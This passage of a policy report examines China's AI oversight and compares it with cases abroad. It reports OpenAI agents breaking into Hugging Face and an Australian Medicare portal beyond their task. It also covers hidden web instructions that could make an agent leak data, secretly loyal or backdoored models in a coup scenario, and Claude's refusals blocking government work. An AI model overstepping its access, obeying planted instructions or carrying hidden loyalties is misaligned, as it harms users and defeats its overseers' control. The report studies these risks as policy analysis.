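The CAC leads on generative AI but shares the work with other agencies, six of which issued the 2023 measures with it. They include the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the police ministry. Agencies' concerns differ, as they showed in March 2026 when responding to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual",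 which warned that the agent could spread misinformation. The warnings reached a very large audience, so having several agencies at work has some benefit.

Much of the technical expertise lies outside the ministries, and TC260 brings it together. Its AI safety group met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, with over 350 people from more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The organisations that drafted the chatbot standard include universities and a police research institute, but also Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so developers helped write the tests they have to pass. Standards bodies elsewhere also rely on industry, since companies know their products best. The danger is that no participant will press for a test that their own employer might fail.

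The committee also lets the CAC influence developers without making law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the CAC has grown cautious about new binding rules and works instead through TC260's yearly safety frameworks.

Professor Zhang Linghan, who helped draft the standard and heads an AI governance institute at a Chinese law university, said in an interview that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. According to the summary in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This is close to an honour system, and it works only if researchers recognise a danger and their managers let them report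 it.

### CAICT's evaluations

Some Chinese institutes do look for dangerous behaviour. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, publishes test results most regularly. It launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, and in July 2025 it released results for 15 models from three of the country's best developers: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

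ChinAI also describes findings from a report that CAICT published that November. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers. They called this a new type of content security risk. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content 200 per cent more often when testers tried to trick it. CAICT did not name the model and kept most of its results anonymous, so customers cannot tell which models are worst and avoid them, and outside researchers cannot check the tests.

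AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Part of the Chinese state has therefore heard from its own experts about a weakness that bears more directly on catastrophic risk and that the approval tests do not measure. The same think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered that unlikely to happen soon. The later attack on Hugging Face makes that forecast harder to defend.

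CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The new round covers AI agents and smartphones as well as coding models. A certificate gives a company a reason to take part and to fix what the testers find, but it is much less effective with a developer that expects to do badly, because that developer can choose not to take part.

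### The China AI Safety and Development Association

A group of Chinese experts launched this association in Paris in February 2025 and presented it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, whereas the British and American institutes test models for dangerous skills such as hacking. The association is a network of existing organisations with an address at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

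The association's influence comes from its people. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that more powerful AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. Xue Lan, another leading figure, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Officials cannot easily dismiss either of them as an alarmist. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the first plenary session on safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

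The association does not appear to have the power to make a developer hand over a model. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models themselves. Singer and colleagues say that some of these tests check whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, but that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear.

The Shanghai laboratory probably comes closest to a national testing centre. It trains large models, so its engineers understand aspects of their behaviour that an outside tester may miss. But Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, points out that it also competes with the companies whose models it might judge. He finds little public evidence that it can legally demand an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect approval. An engineer there who suspected that a rival had built the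 grid-breaking model would apparently have no right to test it.

Triolo thinks outsiders have been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because Beijing often spreads responsibility for important technologies across overlapping bodies. This is a fair point about research, where the spread may even protect an unpopular line of work. But somebody has to be responsible for ordering a halt, and in China that is still the CAC and the leaders above it. The CAC lacks independence because it answers to those leaders.

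### The state of the law

Recent legislation has not given regulators a test for catastrophic risk. The AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, commits the state to support research and strengthen risk monitoring, but AI Safety in China found no new duties for developers in it. TC260's emergency-response guidelines for generative AI providers could be very important if a model caused harm after release, but they barely mention the risks of the most capable systems.

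The rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, have more substance. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that they include a ban on AI partners for minors. Chinese regulators can evidently still write binding rules without a general AI law when a particular harm worries them enough.

China has no general AI law. In 2025 the newsletter AI Safety in China interpreted the official legislative plans as showing no urgency to pass one. It also noted that the country's first national standards on AI security addressed current harms and left out emerging frontier risks. By October 2026 the newsletter was covering draft AI laws written by experts. These drafts have no official force, but scholars' objections helped soften the 2023 measures, and their proposals could make a later law stricter.

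### Strong on content, thin on catastrophe

The text of the chatbot standard is the best evidence for the common claim that Chinese oversight is strong on content but weak on catastrophic risk. People who work in the system describe it similarly. At the 2026 World AI Conference, contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin, writing with colleagues, also reports comparatively little attention to weapons misuse, and says that leading laboratories treated safety as a matter of complying with rules. Several developers said American chip restrictions left them too little computing power for testing. That may be partly true, but the developers also want the chips for other reasons.

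The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise to strengthen it may mean preventing runaway AI, protecting political stability, or both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns foreigners seeking common ground that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A foreign government that welcomes stricter Chinese safety rules without reading them could unintentionally endorse censorship.

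Triolo attended the same conference and was more hopeful, because he saw researchers and officials taking cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control more seriously than a year before. The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin was mostly describing what regulators enforce and companies prioritise, while Triolo was mostly describing what research institutes are learning to test.

TC260's safety frameworks have moved in the direction Triolo describes. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second edition, published in September 2025. On the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called that edition's emphasis on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported. The third edition followed a year later, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)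 lists one of the CAC's technical centres among the new edition's drafters. In the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and might advance faster than people can foresee and control.

The new framework still puts innovation first and still defines risk very broadly. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, notes that the framework lists "cognitive warfare" and threats to state ideology alongside catastrophic risks, and counts other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI. More usefully, the framework proposes that agents have only the permissions they need and that a person approve their high-risk actions.

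According to the commentary, the framework shapes national standards, which in turn shape industry rules and company practice. There is reason to doubt that these standards, rules and practices will address the catastrophic risks in the framework. The first framework, in 2024, already discussed biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control, but the chatbot standard issued the following April included neither.

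Agents may be an exception. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The policy calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world. Unlike the frameworks, this standard could bind developers. Its value will depend on whether it makes them test what an agent can do and whether it applies before public release.

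China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure. That threat is a good reason to test Chinese models for the same abilities, but it also gives his ministry a reason to want a model that has them. In the commitment condition, this raises the benefit of a waiver.

Open-weight release is the hardest gap to close because the government has strong reasons to leave it open. Xi Jinping told the 2026 conference that China remained committed to open-source AI, and Trivium China thinks this is because free Chinese models give Beijing a rare chance to draw other countries into its technology. But he also called for new laws and systems for monitoring risk, and Trivium China thinks stronger controls on open releases could follow. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials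 were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. By October, AI Safety in China was explaining new export controls on AI and said they did not mean the end of open weights. Export controls could give officials a reason to examine a model before its weights leave the country, but officials may look for different things if their aim is to protect a national advantage rather than prevent a disaster.

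## How information is lost between the developer and the state

China's approval tests do not measure catastrophic risk, so regulators in Beijing will usually learn that a model is dangerous only if somebody tells them. The warning has to pass through several people, each of whom may be better off keeping quiet.

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and wants something different. The principal can reward good results, but this encourages cheating if the agent also reports the results. Overseeing AI involves a chain of these relationships, in which a ministry relies on local officials, who rely on managers, who rely on engineers.

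### What each person gains by keeping quiet

Suppose an engineer finds that a model can break into electricity grids. Reporting this could delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for months, and managers risk losing customers and investors to a rival. They also have an easy excuse to put off reporting it, because the test used an artificial set-up and they can always order another.

City and provincial officials come next. Their careers depend partly on growth and investment, and some have a favoured local company to protect, as Anhui province does with the AI company iFlytek. The central regulator may have approved an earlier version of the same model, so a warning could make that decision look poor.

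Small losses along the chain add up. If each of these four passes on a bad result 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the leaders only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of the time. The figure could be lower for the most serious results, because a finding that would stop a launch hurts everyone in the chain. If one person can safely go straight to the leaders, the other three matter much less.

### Air pollution before and after automatic monitoring

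Bad news about AI that never reaches the state is hard to measure, but economists have measured something similar for air pollution in China. Local officials' promotions depended partly on cleaner air, and their own environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to Beijing, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or record a lower number. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official figures, and people began to doubt the government's numbers. The government later built a network of automatic monitors that sent readings to Beijing and the public in real time.

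Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, used this change to work out how much pollution cities had been hiding. They found the exact date of the switch in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations, and looked at readings of PM10 (dust and other particles up to 10 micrometres across). The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, so readings from cities that had reported honestly should have continued much as before. The economists fitted separate trends to the readings before and after the switch, allowing for weather and season, and measured the gap between the two trends on the day of the switch.

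Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the switch. Satellite measurements showed no jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. A separate estimate from satellite and weather data put the true earlier level 29 per cent above what cities had reported. These figures suggest that cities had been hiding about a fifth to a third of their PM10.

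Of the 74 cities the economists could test individually, 33 showed clear statistical evidence of under-reporting. Under-reporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities, but had little to do with how many local officials had been convicted of corruption. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which mattered much less to a city's grade, rose by only 6 per cent. The targets therefore seem to explain the concealment better than the dishonesty of particular officials does.

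Cities could switch before the deadline, so some might have chosen a clean season to disguise the jump. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched on the deadline. A bigger problem is that another 49 cities reported nothing for more than two months before their switch, which made individual estimates for them unreliable. The method also can't show who changed the figures or how.

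Automation made cheating harder, but officials could still interfere with the air around a sensor. Some sprayed water near the monitors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private companies to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then gave more of their other contracts to the company that ran their monitors. The chance of such a contract in any quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air while satellites showed no change, and officials took less action against polluters near the stations.

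The rise in contracts appeared only in cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion undid between 65 and 130 per cent of any improvement from the reform. The estimate is rough, and cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this evidence is less reliable than the study of the switch to automatic monitors. It still suggests that hiring an outside inspector may not solve the problem.

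### Inspectors from Beijing

The central government also sent its own teams to bypass local officials. Caixin's *Cities' Pollution Violations Have Inspectors Fuming* (2017) describes three teams that visited Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing in late 2016. They included officials from the environment ministry and the Party's anti-corruption watchdog and personnel department, so local leaders had reason to worry about their careers. The teams found missed targets and widespread violations in all three cities.

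It is less clear that such visits have lasting effects. Coal power plants cut their sulphur dioxide during inspections, partly by generating less electricity, but pollution returned to its earlier level within about two months. *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China* (Feng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the improvement lasted, mainly for PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the "Miracle Drug" of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality* found no significant effect on sulphur dioxide. Because these results are mixed, the inspections are better evidence that Beijing can find out what local officials are hiding than that it can change what they do once the inspectors leave.

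Beijing still uses environmental inspection teams, and has had to supervise them too. Trivium China's *Beijing tightens control over environmental inspection teams* (2025) reports new rules under which inspectors face formal penalties for a range of offences.

### What carries over to AI

Automatic monitors worked because everyone agrees what PM10 is and a machine can measure it. No agreed instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The result of a hacking test depends on which tools the testers give the model, how long they let it work and how hard they try to bring out its full ability. A developer can therefore get a reassuring result by running a weak test, without falsifying anything. Sending that result to Beijing in real time would not make it more informative. The amount of computing a developer uses is easier to measure, and a later section considers tamper-resistant ways to measure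 it.

AI oversight also has no equivalent of satellite surveillance. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they have no way to check a company's claims about a model it keeps internal.

Targets could also distort what cities report. If Beijing started grading cities on how few AI incidents they reported, the number would probably fall even if the models became no safer. A private company hired to test models might also be lenient with a developer that could offer it other work, as the monitoring companies apparently were with cities.

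Central inspection looks more promising for AI than it did for pollution. China had about 1,500 national pollution monitoring stations, but it has only a few frontier developers, in a few large cities. A team with its own specialists could visit all of them regularly and run its own tests on unreleased models. This would make it harder for managers and local officials to hide things from the leadership, but it wouldn't help if the leadership itself wanted a dangerous capability.

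### Secrecy law and travel restrictions

A warning that gets stuck in this chain could still come out through a journalist, a campaign group or a colleague abroad. Chinese law makes all of these routes risky. A revised anti-espionage law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" even if they are not state secrets. The revised state secrets law of 2024 added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A report showing that a model can attack power grids could plausibly fall under these laws, and an engineer has no reliable way to find out before sharing it.

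Other countries keep such things secret too, and publishing a working method for attacking power grids would be reckless anywhere. But an engineer in China who published only a general warning could not count on an independent court to distinguish it from a working method. Censorship also limits what Chinese newspapers can print, and campaign groups need official approval to operate. The secrecy laws also create problems for foreign auditors, which a later section covers.

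Foreign travel has become harder for the people in China most likely to know about a danger. The Straits Times reported in May 2026, citing unnamed sources, that some AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). The Business Times reported that by September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

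A separate regulation, which took effect on 15 September, allows the government to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The law firm Han Kun (2026) reads it fairly narrowly, as requiring a violation and written notice to the person, and as not allowing a ban based only on someone's occupation or employer. These safeguards don't seem to help with the approval requirement, since officials reportedly put people on that list because of their importance to the country. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian adds that the government can define the relevant security and criminal activities vaguely and change those definitions easily.

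The restrictions are meant to keep valuable technology in China, but they may also suppress safety warnings, though there is no sign that officials intended this. Researchers who rarely meet foreign colleagues have fewer chances to compare worrying results, and someone who wanted to speak freely from abroad might have to leave their family behind.

### Reporting a danger from inside a company

China encourages insiders to report companies to the state. In 2019 its cabinet told regulators to reward and protect people who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Officials might therefore welcome a report from an engineer whose managers were hiding a dangerous result from Beijing. The engineer is much worse off if the official who receives the report has been helping the company, or if the engineer tells the public instead. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor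 who had warned colleagues in a private chat about a new illness resembling SARS. A central government investigation later found the reprimand improper, but Li had already died of Covid-19.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report it to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The danger does not have to involve a breach of the law, so employees can report alarming discoveries that no statute yet forbids. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same thing would have to rely mainly on the state's general whistleblower law, which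 is about law-breaking.

The European Union protects more people, including contractors and former employees. Its AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Someone who reports a breach to the authorities and gets no proper response can go to the press and keep their protection, and in an emergency they can go to the press first. But the directive protects only people who report a breach. It also leaves classified information to national law, so it offers little to somebody working on a secret military project.

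Given these gaps, an engineer in San Francisco or Paris could still lose their career for giving a warning. Their main advantage over an engineer in Beijing is access to a court that can rule against the company or the government.

### OpenAI's late warning to Australia

Developers in open societies hide things too, and a recent American case shows how long an incident can take to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient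 records.

According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI discovered the break-in during a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the notification to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours.

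Information also moved slowly inside the Australian government. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. One official wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, which suggests that a democratic government can also want to control bad news.

Neither the courts nor the press uncovered the breach, which supports the objection in one important respect. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. California's duty to report safety incidents probably would not have helped either, since it covers much graver harm.

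Events after the email differed from what one would expect in China. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. He said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Journalists obtained OpenAI's email. A senator asked for the internal correspondence, and the minister released almost 100 pages that showed delays by her own officials as well as by the company. Kwon travelled from the United States to answer questions in public and admitted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough".

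Most of this scrutiny came from Australia, whose parliament and newspapers would be just as free to investigate an agent from a Chinese company. But they would find it harder to get the developer's account. The company might need its government's approval to disclose what it had found, and an executive on the travel list would need permission to attend the hearing.

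## When the government is itself the danger

Giving officials more access to a developer helps them learn what its staff know, but also gives them more to misuse. To oversee the maker of the imagined grid-breaking model, a government needs the test results, the names of the engineers who understand the model, a working copy and the authority to order changes. A government that wanted to attack a neighbour's grid would need the same things.

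The harm stronger oversight could do depends on what the government can already take from companies. Chinese officials can already demand a model without an AI safety law, so a new law would add little to their power, though its test results could help the armed forces choose a model. Where officials need a statute or a warrant to gain access to a company, an oversight law gives them legal power as well as test results.

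### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, describe the most extreme misuse of this kind. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Seizing power now takes the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse.
2. AI will become better than the best human experts at the work involved, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.
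3. AI systems will be able to replace enough of the people who might refuse.
4. A few leaders will control these systems, because they have made the systems loyal to themselves or kept comparable ones from everyone else.

If all four hold, a small group could take over even an established democracy. Forethought's own summary of *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the most likely plotters. The AI's loyalty to them could be open, as when AI systems working for a president put his orders above the law. It could also be secret, if an insider trained a model to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone.

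An unchecked overseer could make the fourth premise true with ordinary safety powers. It could forbid the public release of a dangerous model while the army kept a copy, giving the government a capability that nobody else had. It could also order changes, supposedly for safety, that made a model more obedient to the ruler.

The weakest premise is that AI can replace the people who might refuse orders. Holding a capital city still takes soldiers, because software can't physically staff a roadblock. Developers also can't yet make their systems reliably obedient. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Australia's health insurance portal, which OpenAI did not want, and a plotter would take a considerable risk by relying on a system like that.

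However, a plotter may not need to replace everyone. Suppose an illegal surveillance programme stays secret only if none of its staff talks, and each person has a 2 per cent chance of talking. With 100 staff, the chance that it stays secret is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If AI replaces all but 10 of them, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. The calculation assumes that each person decides independently, when in reality people often speak up or stay silent together, but it shows why a partial replacement could matter.

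In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three routes to power: a military coup, a private group that builds its own AI-controlled force, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The objection about soldiers is strongest against the first two. It is much weaker against elected leaders, who already command the police and army and would mainly need to replace analysts and clerks. Their route is therefore the most plausible in the near term, and access to developers would help it most.

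### Safety and censorship use the same tools

Developers train a chatbot to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch some of what the training misses. These techniques can keep it from explaining how to make nerve gas or from discussing the Tiananmen Square killings, depending on who chooses the forbidden subjects. Monitoring can also serve either purpose, including the monitoring that China's chatbot standard requires and the safeguards in Anthropic's commercial models that detect harmful use as it happens. A government that gained control of such a system could use it to find dissidents by changing what the system looks for.

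*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often language models refused questions about political figures, depending on the language of the question and where the figure came from. Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about those from other regions. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when the questions were in Russian. But Google's Gemini had a clearly higher overall refusal rate when used through its own interface, because of its safety filters. An American company's caution can therefore look much like censorship if researchers only count refusals. The study also counted as refusals some answers that merely mentioned a lack of information about the person.

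To separate political control from general caution, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on 116 harmful prompts in English. Half were political and half were not, and the two halves were similar in severity. The researchers then calculated

(Chinese refusals on political prompts − Chinese refusals on other prompts) − (American refusals on political prompts − American refusals on other prompts)

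If Chinese models were simply more cautious about everything, the subtraction would remove the difference. Suppose they refused 60 per cent of political prompts and 50 per cent of the others, while American models refused 30 and 40 per cent. The result would be 10 − (−10), or 20 percentage points of extra refusal on politics. (These percentages are invented to show the method.)

The study's conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that authoritarian information control "reproduces" in the models' guardrails. But eight models are too few for a very strong statistical test. The researchers checked how many of the 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four gave a gap at least as large as the real one, so the lowest possible result was 1 in 70, or about 1.4 per cent. Counting refusals also misses a model that answers smoothly but leaves out whatever embarrasses the government, and users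 are less likely to notice an omission than a refusal.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Anthropic allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and launches the strike itself. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

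The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred companies that supply the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Within about a week, the Treasury had removed Claude and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it.

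The administration mainly argues that officials should decide how the country fights because they answer to the president and the public for it, and a supplier does not. The America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology puts operations at risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, which would leave existing legal limits on surveillance in place. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised its concerns or would ever hold a veto over the department.

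Officials also feared that Claude might refuse at a critical moment. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing government users' tasks. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its two lines. An Anthropic executive had also asked questions about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon later argued that Anthropic might secretly add restrictions before delivering a model, and that military testing might not catch them.

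Critics accept that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and one, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, grants that Claude raises some real concerns about reliability. They object to the label and the ban's breadth. Quartz (2026) reports that both laws behind the label were meant to protect federal systems from foreign adversaries, and that the Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The company can't see or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Some of the refusals occurred when a health agency used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the overseas operation.

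Critics also doubt that officials believed their own warning. Before calling Anthropic's product a danger, Hegseth had threatened to force the company to keep supplying it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using the company's new Mythos model. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* calls the designation pretextual. As for lawful uses, Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, a use could be lawful only because no legislature had considered it.

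### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures under review | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | None |
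| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted on a refused contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The two decisions can stand together because the laws differ. The D.C. Circuit majority decided that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the 2018 law when it openly trains the model to refuse. On that reading the company's motives don't matter, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt its noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes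 her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request in November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

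The courts did restrain the government. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* describes how Rita Lin, the California judge, temporarily blocked the broadest measures within a month. The lawsuit also made the government disclose its reasons, which filled a four-page memo. The government then backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with models already in military use. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, whereas in China, Alibaba thanked the regulators who fined it.

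But the courts protected the company better than they did its two limits on surveillance and weapons. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, so it can choose one that sets no such limits. Neither court had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer with less money might have given in before any court ruled.

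The Pentagon was acting as a customer in this dispute, not as a safety regulator, so the case is only indirect evidence about oversight. But Hegseth used the threat of a security designation to press a developer to drop restrictions it considered essential for safety. A licensing law would give a future administration a stronger threat, because losing a licence could stop a developer from selling to anyone.

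### Limits on the overseer

One safeguard is to divide the powers, so that the officials who judge a model gain nothing from misusing it. In the Pentagon case, the same official, Michael, negotiated the contract and then wrote the memo calling the other side a security risk. Defence regulations require a risk assessment from a different under secretary, the one for intelligence, and the government conceded in court that it had made procedural errors. For the grid-breaking model, dividing the powers would mean keeping the armed forces out of the testing body and requiring that body to get another institution's approval before sharing a model with them.

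A law can also restrict what an overseer may see and order. Inspectors could run their tests on the developer's premises and record how dangerous the model is, but leave without a copy of the model or the attacks it produced. The law could let them delay a release or require a repair, but give them no say over how the model answers political questions. But inspectors who can't keep the attack code will find it harder to help grid operators fix the vulnerabilities it exploits, or to check later that the developer's repair works.

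Public reporting makes misuse harder to hide, but a duty to explain does little if officials can skip it without consequences. Both American laws require a written finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and one also requires the Pentagon to explain its decision to Congress. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not describe any alternatives he had considered. Lin found that the procedural errors were not harmless. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the appeals court's majority found the shortfalls in the case before it harmless.

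Davidson and colleagues also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties. This is difficult because a loyalty could depend on a backdoor, so auditors would need to examine a model's training records and inner workings as well as its answers. The auditors would also have to be independent of anyone who might have planted the loyalty, including the government. A Chinese company is unlikely to report a backdoor that the state ordered, even though companies are supposed to look for backdoors under the chatbot standard.

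The report also recommends that developers share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers helps if one has tampered with its model, but not if they all accept the same terms, which is roughly what Hegseth told Anthropic had happened.

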